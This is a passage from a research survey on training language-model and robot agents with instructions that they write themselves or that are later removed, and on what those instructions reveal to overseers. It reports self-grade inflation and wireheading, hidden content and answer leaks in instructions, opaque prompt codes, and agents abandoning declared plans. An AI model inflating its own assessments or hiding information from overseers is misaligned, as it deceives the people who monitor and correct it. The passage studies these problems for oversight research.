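Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than never rewarding them, but still better than GRPO without guidance, which reached 32.0%. Starting the reward at step 15 or 25 was also worse than starting it at step 40.

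Training the guidance separately did not work either. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the outcome of each episode and had it score the labels that Qwen3-1.7B had produced partway through. The small model's labels improved, but when they used the result in reinforcement learning, training was unstable or the gains did not last. They attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed set of episodes and the new situations the agent reaches as it improves.

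### The incentive to write favourable assessments

A model rewarded for positive labels can get more reward by writing more of them. In the invented episode, changing the one negative label to positive would raise the total reward from 1.4 to 1.6 if the agent still went back to clean the cup. If the positive label led the agent to put the dirty cup away, it would lose the reward of 1 for success. At λ = 1, and ignoring any effect on later labels, an honest "negative" therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, which many honest criticisms will not do.

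The same incentive exists in failed episodes. If the agent acts equally badly throughout a group of failed episodes but the labels differ by chance, GRPO makes the most positive set of labels more likely. The label rewards can also be large compared with the reward for success. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps, so a long failure with only positive labels could earn about 5, while a quick success earns less than 2.

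Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this incentive in its simplest form. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions under three conditions. In the first, the models graded their own answers from 0 to 1, and the grade was the reward. In the second, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, they did not grade themselves.

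When Llama's reward on a summarising task was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, quality was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy in this setting, because a grade of 1 always earns more than honest work if the reward for honest work is capped below 1. But the effect varied by task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right.

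In Self-Guide, by contrast, success still counts towards the reward and an inaccurate label can lead to a worse action, both of which weaken the incentive but do not remove it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes the related risk that a model that judges its own work may produce whatever its judgement favours. An agent could learn to take actions that look productive, such as gathering more information, and then give them honest but undeserved positive labels.

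Wang and colleagues rely on the reward's schedule for protection. They delay the reward because early labels are unreliable, and withdraw it because it could pull the final policy away from the task. They note that the reward is not potential-based. Self-Guide's labels therefore lack the guarantee that adding a potential-based reward does not change which policy is best. That guarantee holds because a potential-based reward is based on the change in a fixed score of the agent's situation, so going in circles adds no reward overall.

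Removing the reward ends the direct incentive to inflate labels but does not by itself correct those that have already become too favourable. The environment's reward can correct them only where accurate labels lead to better actions. In Africa and Ting's experiment, self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 on average, even when the grades had no effect on the reward.

Wang and colleagues do not report whether the labels inflated. Tracking how often failed episodes receive positive labels as training proceeds would test this directly. They already had a suitable judge in Qwen3-32B, which compared labels with episode outcomes, but they used it to train a separate guidance model rather than to check the labels of the model that was rewarding itself.

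Their best indirect evidence comes from mixing versions of the model. They used the version from training step 40 to choose actions and varied the version that wrote the guidance. Success on WebShop was 18.0% with guidance from step 10, 25.0% with guidance from step 40 and 27.0% with guidance from step 80. The average score, which also gives credit for partly suitable purchases, rose from 39.8 to 51.2 and then to 60.5. The guidance therefore became more useful while its labels earned reward, which would be unlikely if it had turned into empty praise. But the reason given with each label earns no reward and could have improved even if the labels became inflated.

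### HiPER: subgoals without self-assessment

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train one model to write guidance for itself, but they do not ask it to judge its own work. Before each action, the model writes SWITCH or KEEP and then a subgoal, such as finding the cup. After SWITCH it writes a new subgoal, and after KEEP it copies the previous one, so one subgoal can guide many actions.

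The policy gradient has a separate term for each of these decisions. Write s for the situation, g for the subgoal, g′ for the previous subgoal, and q for the switching decision, which is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP:

∇J = average of Σ [A_switch ∇log π(q | s, g′) + q A_goal ∇log π(g | s) + A_act ∇log π(a | s, g)].

The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and each A is an advantage. A_goal compares the reward that follows a new subgoal with the reward expected when the model picks a new subgoal in that situation. A_act compares the reward that follows an action with the reward expected under the current subgoal. So a good subgoal and a poor action can receive different credit.

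HiPER builds on proximal policy optimization, so an additional network estimates the expected rewards. The advantage of a switching decision is (q − β) times the estimated gain from a new subgoal, where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the model's current probability of switching. If keeping the old subgoal is worth 0.4, a new one is worth 0.7 and β is 0.2, then SWITCH has an advantage of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and KEEP has −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06, so training on either decision makes switching more likely.

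This separate credit accounts for about half of HiPER's gain. On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 68.2% with ordinary proximal policy optimization. Requiring subgoals raised this to 81.3%, and the separate advantages raised it to 95.3%. With GRPO, requiring subgoals left the result almost unchanged, at 69.8% compared with 71.1%.

With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, slightly above Self-Guide's 95.3% and 80.5%. The two studies used different prompts and lengths of training, so this gap is weak evidence that HiPER is better. But their GRPO baselines were within two points of each other on both tests, so the scores are roughly comparable. HiPER's results suggest that an agent can reach this level without earning reward for its own assessments.

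### Why these models keep writing

In both HiPER and Self-Guide, the model was still writing its own instructions at the end of training. HiPER's model switched subgoals more often early in training, then settled at a rate between never switching and switching at every step. The subgoals did not help at first, since requiring them before training lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's success on ALFWorld from 8.3% to 2.9%. Reinforcement learning might have removed them if the model had been free to leave them out, as may have happened to the abstractions in RLAD's single model. HiPER's required output format discourages this, and Self-Guide makes a separate call for guidance before every action, so the model cannot go straight to acting.

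A model can write the text that a format requires and then ignore it, as happened with the sub-questions in *Plan Before Search*. In Self-Guide's experiment with mixed versions, the same action policy did better with guidance from later in training, which shows that the guidance affects the actions. The equivalent test for HiPER would replace a subgoal with a different one and check whether the agent acts differently.

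## Instructions used in training and then removed

Some systems use instructions only during training, unlike HiPER and Self-Guide, whose models still write themselves instructions afterward. An instruction leads the model to try something it would rarely try otherwise, training reinforces whatever works, and the model must then do the same thing without the instruction.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces during training, and ordinary sampling mostly produces variants of what the model already does. Suppose a robot must make ten movements in a row to close a door, and each has a probability of 0.1 under its usual prompt. If the movements are independent, the robot will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. With a different prompt that raises each probability to 0.8, it would succeed about once in nine attempts. A prompt can do this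 because it stays in the context for the whole attempt and shifts every choice in the same direction, whereas sampling noise varies from one step to the next.

### Prompt Driven Exploration

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (PDE; Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a command in ordinary language and outputs movements. Each task has a standard command, the only one the robot receives after training. During training, the robot also receives other commands, but the reward is 1 for completing the original task and 0 otherwise, whatever command it was given.

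One standard command was "close the microwave". In the recorded attempts before training, the robot never closed the microwave when given this command. It picked up a mug, carried it towards the microwave and stopped, perhaps because it had learned a similar task that involved putting a mug inside. With the same weights, the robot sometimes closed the door when the prompt was "push on the microwave door until it shuts" or the ungrammatical "do not close the cabinet close microwave".

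PDE finds such prompts through a search that leaves the robot's weights unchanged. The search has ten rounds, each with three steps:

- The robot makes ten attempts under each of five candidate prompts.
- A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, looks at frames from the attempts, describes in a sentence what the robot did under each prompt, and proposes five new prompts.
- Any prompt that led to at least one success joins a pool.

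The descriptions matter most when every attempt fails and the rewards don't show which prompts are better. For example, one robot picked up a green container but did not place it fully on a rack. Adding the word "completely" to the command fixed this.

Reinforcement learning then trains the robot's weights with proximal policy optimization. Each attempt uses the standard command with probability α and otherwise a random prompt from the pool, where

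α = s/0.5, kept between 0.05 and 1,

and s is a running average of the success rate under the standard command. If s is 0.1, one attempt in five uses the standard command. Once s reaches 0.5, they all do.

Each update also trains the robot under both prompts. If the robot took action a in situation o under a pool prompt p, the update replaces the usual log-probability of that action with

½ log π(a | o, p) + ½ log π(a | o, p₀),

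where p₀ is the standard command. A successful push on the door thus also becomes more likely under "close the microwave". On one set of ten tasks, success during training reached 59.6% with this rule. It reached 45.0% when each update used only the prompt behind the attempt, and 49.6% when it used only the standard command.

The main test used 120 simulated tasks, which were altered versions of tasks from the robot's earlier training. The table gives percentage success rates under the standard command.

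| Tasks | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.3 | 13.3 | 19.5 |
| Medium | 45.1 | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| Easy | 94.3 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| All | 43.5 | 58.4 | 63.3 |

Without any training, the better prompts raised success on the hard tasks from 1.3% to 6.4%. Searching for them added only 0.4% to the number of simulated steps.

Results varied widely between tasks. With another robot model, GR00T, PDE learned five hard tasks on which ordinary training never succeeded, but it failed on three where ordinary training reached success rates of 92%, 56% and 4%. Both methods failed on most of the hard tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can only elicit movements the robot has already learned.

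On a real robot arm, PDE succeeded in 27 of 60 trials across three tasks, compared with 12 after ordinary training and 9 before training.

Varied wording alone does not explain the results. On one set of tasks, the untrained robot succeeded 29.2% of the time with PDE's prompts and 6.8% of the time with random rewordings of the standard command.

### Carrying the behaviour back to the standard command

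A robot that learns a behaviour under one prompt may not show it under another. When the robot trained only with the single best prompt for each task, it reached 65.4% during training but 39.6% when tested with the standard commands. When it trained with the whole pool of prompts and gradually returned to the standard command, it scored 63.8% on the same test. The two training methods differ in both the number of prompts and the schedule, so this comparison can't establish which matters more.

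Jiang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the robot's choices under the pool prompts and under the standard command. It fell from 1.21 at the start of training to 0.34 at the end, so the pool prompts made less difference by then. On the microwave task, the trained robot succeeded 95.2% of the time under five rewordings it had never seen.

The results with language models were weaker. The version of PDE closest to self-prompting was a programming experiment in which the model read its own attempts and wrote its own alternative prompts. After four batches, the model trained with PDE solved 54.6% of new problems without those prompts, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training, but ordinary training finished ahead. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, used for both training and testing, PDE led 48.9% to 45.8% after the first of three rounds, but both methods finished at 53.3%.

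### A robot that keeps its prompts

*Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of robot model but never changes the model's weights. Its method, SARL, learns which command to give in each situation, and the robot still receives these commands after training.

A vision-language model proposes commands based on the camera image and the task. SARL saves the first 32, 64 or 100 as its options. It learns a value Q(s, z) for giving command z in situation s. It samples commands with probabilities that rise exponentially with these values, as RLPrompt did with tokens. If the command earns reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves Q(s, z) towards r plus the average value of the commands SARL might choose in s′. A command can therefore gain value by making a later success more likely.

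SARL has to learn these values from experience because a sensible command may not have the expected effect. In a task that required moving a hammer, commands naming the hammer could make the robot pick up a spoon, while "move down and grasp" worked. In another task, the word "drop" made the robot release a piece of sushi before it reached the bowl. A vision-language model that chose commands from the record of earlier steps kept making such mistakes.

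On tasks with several stages, SARL raised success from near zero to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 attempts. On a set of ten simulated tasks, it made significant progress on five, but no method in the comparison solved four of the ten. The tests on a real robot began with three demonstrations per task, in which a person gave the robot its commands, and each measurement used ten trials.

The vision-language model makes SARL slow, and Bhatia and colleagues want to find out whether the robot can work without it after training. But keeping the commands lets an observer see which one was active during each movement, whereas after PDE an observer sees only "close the microwave".

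### Five strategies for mathematics problems

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, use five fixed instructions for every mathematics problem. The instructions are to work backwards from the result, construct an example that attains a bound, look for symmetry, split the problem into independent parts, and restate it in another field. In each group of eight answers, the model generates five with one instruction each and three with none.

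To carry what works over to the model without instructions, the method adds distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Here both are the same model, with and without an instruction. The objective is

J = (average reward with instructions) − β KL(T⁺ ‖ S).

T⁺ is the distribution of correct answers written under the instructions, S is the model's distribution of answers given only the question, and β is 0.1. The update treats T⁺ as fixed, so in practice it makes the model more likely to give each correct answer when the instruction that led to it is removed.

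This kind of transfer predates the current work on reasoning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a long prompt to make a model behave better, then trained the model to behave the same way without it, a method they called context distillation. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to other kinds of instructions and to worked examples. Neither paper used a reward for getting the task right. Dilkes and colleagues add such a reward and distil only correct answers, so an instruction does not have to help on every problem. In a single run that distilled all the answers, the score was 12.9% below that of ordinary training.

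The five instructions came from a pool of ten strategies that two Claude models had drawn from solved problems. Qwen3-4B tried 250 problems under every strategy. The chosen five led to at least one correct answer on 235 problems, and the worst possible set of five would have done so on 227, so the choice of strategies made little difference. The 235 is also weak evidence about whether instructions help at all, because it counts 240 attempts per problem (16 under each of three wordings of each strategy), and the paper gives no result for 240 attempts without instructions.

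One test gave models 256 attempts at each of 120 harder competition problems. The instructions raised the share of problems that an untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once from 51.2% to 54.4%, but lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The training results followed the same pattern. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with no instructions at test time. Ordinary training uses DAPO, the variant of GRPO that trained RLAD's follower.

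| Model and answer limit | Ordinary training | Instructions and distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4,000 tokens | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 tokens | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4,000 tokens | 36.1 | 34.5 |

The gain in the first row comes from five runs and is probably real, though small. Instructions without distillation reached 24.8% in that row, so most of the gain may depend on distillation, but the difference between the two versions is uncertain. The other rows have three runs each and are even less certain. Dilkes and colleagues suggest predicting whether the method will help by comparing an untrained model's success over many attempts with and without the instructions, which takes little compute.

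### SAGE: hints only when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question if all the answers in a group are wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For small p this is roughly Gp. With eight answers, it is about 8% when p is 0.01 and 99% when p is 0.5.

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own hints for questions where none of its answers are right. Their method, SAGE, gives the model the reference solution and asks it to write a hint at one of three levels of detail. The model first tries the question without a hint, then with more detailed hints, one level at a time, until at least one of its answers is right. It gets no hints at test time.

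The paper illustrates the levels with the problem of finding every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The mildest hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b. The next is to combine the two expressions so that b cancels. The strongest gives the expressions, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the instruction to subtract 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7. The result is −56, so b + 7 must divide 56 and b is 21 or 49.

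The strongest hint gives the model much of the solution, but SAGE has some protection against hints that give all of it, since a hint that makes every answer right produces no update.

SAGE raised the average accuracy of three models on six mathematics tests by 1.2 to 2.0 points over GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three, gained the most. It never solved 30.0% of its training questions with SAGE, compared with 40.2% with GRPO. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 2.3 times as long with SAGE as with GRPO.

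Liao and colleagues also compared sources of hints on questions that Qwen3-4B had never solved in training. At the middle level of detail, accuracy after 200 training steps was 56.4% with hints from the current model and 56.5% with hints from GPT-5. In a 400-step run, it was 58.3% with the model's own hints and 56.5% with GPT-5's. With hints the model had written before training, accuracy was 55.4%. These results support updating the hints as the model improves, but they come from only one experiment.

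SAGE has no separate distillation step. It trains the model to answer with the hint in its context, and relies on the shared weights to improve answers without it. When Liao and colleagues left the hint out of the update but still sampled answers with it, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. PDE also did worse when its updates used only the standard command. Such updates push the model towards answers or movements it would rarely produce in that context, which can make training unstable. PDE and the method of Dilkes and colleagues both train the model with and without the instruction.

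### HiLL: rewarding hints that the model can do without

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate model to write the hints. Their method, HiLL, gives this model a question, one of the follower's failed answers and the reference solution. It writes four hints, and the follower attempts the question eight times with each. HiLL trains both models with GRPO.

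A hint can lead to right answers without teaching the follower anything it can use later. Xia and colleagues give the example of a follower that cannot simplify an expression. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step it might have thought of, while "note that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3)" takes the step for it. To tell such hints apart, HiLL measures how much more probable a correct answer y is with the hint z than without it:

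ρ = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x).

They call this hint reliance. If ρ averages ρ̄ over the correct answers, and the follower's success rate is p_z with the hint and p without it, then

p ≥ p_z exp(−ρ̄).

If the follower succeeds 50% of the time with the hint and its average reliance on the hint is 2.3, it must succeed at least 5% of the time without the hint.

The bound compares the same weights with and without the hint, so it does not prove that training on the hinted answers will help. It also implies that reliance cannot be low when the hint lets the model answer a question it would otherwise almost never get right. If p is 0.001 and p_z is 0.5, the average reliance must be at least 6.2.

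In practice, HiLL divides each answer's reliance by its length in tokens, and the bound no longer applies to the result. The writer's reward for a hint is

R = [1 − (1 − p_z)⁸ − p_z⁸] × exp(−ρ̂/0.3),

where ρ̂ is the average reliance per token, counted as 0 if it is negative. The part in square brackets is high when the eight attempts are likely to include both successes and failures. The other factor, called the transfer weight, lowers the reward for hints that the answers depend on. For a 1,000-token answer with a reliance of 0.1 per token, the weight is 0.72. The total reliance would be 100, which makes the bound practically zero, so the case for the transfer weight rests on the experiments.

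The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the same six mathematics tests without hints. Both studies report the checkpoint with the highest test score, which inflates the score of every trained model in the table.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | SAGE | HiLL without the transfer weight | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

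The transfer weight added 0.9 and 1.5 points. HiLL's training steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model.

The weight also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a question about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the writer trained with the weight used 18 words to suggest expressing the intersection through a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the weight, it used 108 words to define the coordinates and list the equations to write down. The short hint led to one correct answer in eight, and the long hint led to three in eight. Their scores for producing mixed results are 0.66 and 0.98, so the short hint earns a higher reward only if its transfer weight is about 1.5 times as large.

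Xia and colleagues print a second short hint as an example of a conceptual strategy, but it nearly gives away the answer. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint refers to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and "a result just above 25". The length is exactly 25, since its square is 14² + 33² − 2 × 14 × 33 × 5/7 = 625. HiLL is meant to reject hints that leak the answer, but the follower received this one and still got only one of its eight attempts right.

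### What is left to read

Once training has removed an instruction, someone reading the model's input can no longer see what led to the behaviour. After PDE, the robot pushes the microwave door although its command does not mention pushing. A model trained with SAGE may cancel b in the problem about number bases, and a reader would think it found the step without help. RLAD's follower also improved on problems given without abstractions, so training can have this effect even when the designers did not intend to remove the instruction.

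Behaviours also become harder to undo. An engineer can delete a troublesome command from SARL's list, but deleting a prompt from PDE's pool after training changes nothing, because the prompt's effect is already in the robot's weights.

Developers can keep the instructions as a record of training, which is easy with five fixed strategies or PDE's pool of prompts. But HiLL writes four new hints for every question the follower fails completely. If that happens to a third of the 128 questions in each step, 500 steps produce about 85,000 hints.

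Even a complete record of the instructions would not show which ones had a lasting effect. A developer who had also kept the original weights could take an answer from the finished model and calculate its hint reliance, which is how much more probable the answer is under the original model with a hint than without it. If a particular hint makes the answer much more probable, that hint may have helped to teach it. The test would work poorly for the hints that HiLL rewards most, because their correct answers are almost as probable without them.

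## What the chosen instruction tells an overseer

Training that removes the instruction also removes the text that could explain the behaviour. Most of the other systems keep the instruction, so an overseer (a person or program responsible for checking what a model does) can read it before the follower acts on it. How much the overseer learns depends on four questions, each with its own test.

| Question | Test | Where researchers have used it |
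|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the instruction? | Read it, or measure how probable it is as ordinary text | RLPrompt's perplexity scores; printed prompts from p1, RLPE, GPS and RLAD |
| Does the follower use it? | Delete it, or exchange it for another | RLAD's solutions with and without abstractions; Self-Guide's guidance from different stages of training |
| Does it mean the same to the follower as to a person? | Reword it and keep the meaning | PDE's robot, after training, under five rewordings of a command |
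| Does it openly contain everything that passed from writer to follower? | Search for hidden content | The judges in GPS and RLAD; RLAD's attempts to answer from the abstraction alone |

A prompt can pass one test and fail another. RLPrompt's strings fail the first test because they are unreadable, but pass the second because they change the follower's answers. The GPS prompt that disguised an answer as an example could pass the first three, because it is fluent, the follower can use it, and its words have their usual meanings. An overseer can see the leak only by comparing the prompt with the question.

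### Why the instruction is a good place to look

Instructions are short. In p1's mathematics experiments, the follower's answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, while the best prompt is a few hundred words and applies to every question, so an engineer can read it once before the system goes into use. Per-input instructions take more work to review, since Self-Guide writes one before every action, but a program can still check them with less compute than full answers.

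The instruction also comes before the output, which matters most for agents and robots, whose mistakes can be hard to reverse. An overseer who sees the command "drop" before a robot arm moves can still stop the arm.

Finally, the overseer can edit the instruction or refuse it. Changing a model's weights to correct one mistake is slow and can have side effects, but anyone can correct a sentence. Zhang and colleagues corrected the faulty rule about polynomials in one of E-SPL's prompts this way.

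### Why it can mislead

The two main objections are that reward selects an instruction for its effect, whatever its words appear to mean, and that a follower that also sees the input can solve the problem in its own way, regardless of the instruction.

One prompt that Gao and colleagues print illustrates the first objection. They trained it on IFBench, which tests whether models obey constraints, with Qwen3-1.7B as the follower. The prompt raised accuracy from 24.5% to 32.0%, the best result for that model. It is in plain English, and it requires every response to begin and end with one word and to contain "no additional words, no punctuation, and no extra text". Taken literally, this limits every response to one word.

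The follower may ignore that sentence and benefit from the rest of the prompt, or it may obey and give one-word responses. The reward on IFBench depends only on whether the response meets the stated constraints, and a one-word response is unlikely to exceed a limit on capital letters or repeat a forbidden phrase. If the follower obeys, training would have rewarded a prompt that produces useless answers that pass the test. The prompt and the score would be the same either way, so an overseer would have to read the follower's responses to tell which happened.

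### Deleting an instruction and exchanging it

Li, Ning and Kong (2026) found in *The Default Trap* that deleting a follower's instruction to see what changes can miss a strong influence of that instruction. In their main experiment, an agent handling a simulated customer-service request could usefully look up either of two records, A or B. They prepared pairs of plans that differed only in which record to read first, then ran the agent under each plan and with no plan.

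On 96 retail tasks, the model gpt-5.6-luna read A first 90.89% of the time under the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% under the B plan. Deleting the A plan therefore changed its behaviour by about 6 percentage points, and exchanging it for the B plan changed it by about 91. The two results are connected by simple arithmetic:

(A plan − B plan) = (A plan − no plan) + (no plan − B plan)

90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64

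Deletion measures only the first difference on the right. That difference is small whenever the agent would have done the same thing without the plan, even if it would have followed a different plan.

What the agent does without a plan can also depend on trivial details. In a second experiment, with 20 retail tasks, A was the first record in a customer's list and B was the last. With no plan, the same model read A first in 96.7% of runs. When Li and colleagues reversed the list, it never read A first. Reversing the list therefore raised the effect of deleting the A plan from 3.3 points to 100, but the effect of exchanging the plans was 100 points in both cases.

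If an overseer had refused the instruction to read A, the retail agent would still have read A about 85% of the time. Replacing it with an instruction to read B would almost always have worked. An overseer therefore needs to know what the follower does without an instruction before relying on a refusal.

The same problem affects RLAD's measure of adherence. Solutions followed an abstraction only slightly more often when the model had been given it than when it had not. A model that ignores abstractions would produce a small difference, but so would one that follows them and is usually given an approach it would have chosen anyway. Giving the model a different but valid abstraction for the same problem would distinguish the two cases. The mixed versions in Self-Guide come closer to such a test, because they replace one model's guidance with another's while keeping the action policy fixed.

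Deleting an instruction also shortens the input and shifts the position of every later token. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays the same actions and observations to an agent with and without its plan, and compares the agent's internal state at each step. To account for the differences in length and position, the paper recommends further comparisons with filler of the same length, shuffled plans and paraphrases.

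Li and colleagues ran one comparison of this kind. In the retail and airline tasks, a single sentence stating the priority was enough to shift the agent's choice by 86.7 to 100 points. The rest of the plan strengthened this effect in some cases and weakened it in others. A follower can therefore respond strongly to one line of a plan, but this is little evidence of whether it uses the other lines.

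### From the first choice to the finished task

An instruction that controls the next action may have little effect on the final result. Li and colleagues also let agents finish 1,080 task attempts. In the retail and airline tasks, swapping the plans changed the first choice by 82 to 100 points. Success with a plan differed from success without one by −6.7 to +5.1 points, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. With only 28 such tasks, the experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter.

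Agents also abandon plans as they work. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in context. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in order, with any number of extra actions in between. Agents kept between 12.1% and 67.9% of their plans, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73.3% of its shortest plans and 5.9% of its plans with more than ten steps.

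Part of that drop occurs because the measure requires the agent to complete every step. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 0.85, independently of the others, completes a three-step plan 61% of the time and a twelve-step plan 14% of the time. A long plan still gives an overseer a poor forecast of everything the agent will do.

A more lenient score has the opposite problem. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts at fixing software bugs. People had written the standard plan, which was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and validate the fix. The score for compliance combines three fractions:

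compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × absence of unplanned phases)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code and fixes it, but skips both kinds of testing, scores 0.5 for covering half of the phases. It also scores 0.5 for order, since only two of the four phases appear in sequence, and 1 for adding nothing. Its compliance is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63, which seems fairly high given that the agent never tested its work.

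Liu and colleagues also found that an instruction can affect an agent's performance even if the agent does not carry it out. Removing a phase from the plan lowered success even when the agent usually skipped that phase. A poor plan was worse than no plan, and repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and improved success. An overseer who measures only how closely an agent follows an instruction can therefore be wrong about how much the instruction influences it, and vice versa.

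A program can enforce the structure of a plan, though the model still decides how to carry out each step. In another experiment by Oota and colleagues, the model chose one of four kinds of plan, such as working through steps in sequence or dividing the task into subgoals, and a program then ran the matching procedure. Because the program controlled the order of work, the model followed the structure it had declared. Success rates were higher than for agents that only had the plan in context: 92% versus 48% on household tasks, and 44% versus 36% on software tasks. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because the kind of plan that did best on the household tasks runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

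### Rewording the instruction

If the follower understands an instruction as a person would, its behaviour should change after an exchange, which alters the meaning but keeps most of the words. It should not change after a rewording, which keeps the meaning.

Suppose a follower succeeds 40% of the time without an instruction, 60% with the trained instruction, and 45% on average with several faithful rewordings of it. The trained instruction adds 20 percentage points, but the rewordings add only 5 on average. The other 15 depend on wording details that a reader would probably consider unimportant. Using several rewordings matters because any one might be clumsy.

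Training changed how much the wording of a prompt affected PDE's robot. Before training, prompts found by the search worked much better than random rewordings of the standard command. After training, the robot reliably closed the microwave under rewordings it had never seen.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues appear to have reworded the prompts that p1 and RLPE learned. p1's best prompt would be a good one to reword because it repeatedly bans markdown and other formatting. A version that gave each direction once would test whether the follower responds to the content or to the repetition.

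Testing the same instruction on another model provides weaker evidence. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3-8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini, so their effect did not depend on a code specific to Qwen3-8B. But some of RLPrompt's gibberish prompts also transferred between models, so an instruction can work on several models without having an ordinary meaning for any of them.

When training changes both the instructor and the executor, developers can pair one trained model with a copy of the other saved before training. Jacob and colleagues did this in the strategy game, and their retrained executor won fewer games with the original instructor. The drop directly measures how far the pair had moved from ordinary language.

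### Searching for hidden content

The checks in GPS and RLAD search only for the answer to the question. Having a specific target makes the search manageable, but the checks still miss partial solutions. An overseer who wants to know whether an instruction contains anything else has no such target, so failing to find hidden content is weak evidence that there is none.

Limiting what the writer can choose gives a firmer guarantee. A choice among m options conveys at most log₂ m bits of information. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so identifying it takes about 10 bits, which a few sentences of free text can easily hold. A choice among the five mathematical strategies used by Dilkes and colleagues conveys at most 2.3 bits, and a choice from Jiang and colleagues' list of 80 sentences at most 6.3, so neither can specify an AIME answer, however the writer is trained.

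The limit applies to each choice, so it weakens when the writer chooses repeatedly, as SARL does while a robot works. A fixed list also rules out useful advice that nobody thought to include. But people can read and test every option in advance, which is impossible if the writer can compose any text.

### When the follower sees only the instruction

In nearly all of these systems, the follower sees the input as well as the instruction, so it can ignore the instruction and work from the input. An overseer who reads the instruction may then be reading something that had no effect on the output. In Self-Guide, the follower even has the same weights and history as the writer, so it can infer anything that the writer inferred but didn't write down.

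If the follower can't see the input, its output comes from π(y | z) instead of π(y | x, z), so anything in the output that depends on the input must have passed through the instruction. If there are n equally likely answers and the writer can choose among m instructions, with m smaller than n, the follower can be right at most m/n of the time. With four possible answers and two possible instructions, that is half the time. A higher success rate would mean that information was reaching the follower in some other way.

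RLPE's experiment on PlanBench, the block-stacking test, is a partial example. Singhal and colleagues showed the rules for moving blocks only to the writer, so the follower had just the question and the writer's prompt. The writer's directions include a warning that the puzzles are "basically impossible to solve" without some version of the rules. The follower's accuracy of 46.6% is therefore good evidence that the prompts conveyed the rules.

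Restricting the follower ensures that the text matters, but the text can still be a code whose words don't have their ordinary meanings. In Jacob and colleagues' game with shapes and buttons, for example, swapped meanings earned the full reward. Freezing a follower that can already follow English instructions stops its interpretation from shifting, but the writer can still learn to produce strange text that works. Rewording tests are useful here too.

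Withholding the whole input from the follower can also be impractical. For a mathematics problem, the instruction would have to restate the problem, so the model writing it might as well solve the problem itself. Withholding only one part of the input, as in PlanBench, is easier. The overseer then knows that the follower got its information about that part from the instruction, but still can't observe the rest of the follower's reasoning.

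### Why trained prompts are still in English

RLPrompt's standard objective did nothing to keep prompts in English, and many of them became gibberish. p1 and RLPE also train without a KL penalty, but the prompts they print are in ordinary English, most likely because the models that write them already wrote English before this training.

A policy gradient can reinforce only the text that the writer samples. RLPE samples 12,800 prompts in its 50 training steps, and p1 samples 8,000 in 500 steps. If a useful string of fragments has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the untrained writer, it will not appear in samples of that size, so training cannot find it directly. RLPrompt's writer did not favor fluent text, so it sampled strings of fragments from the start.

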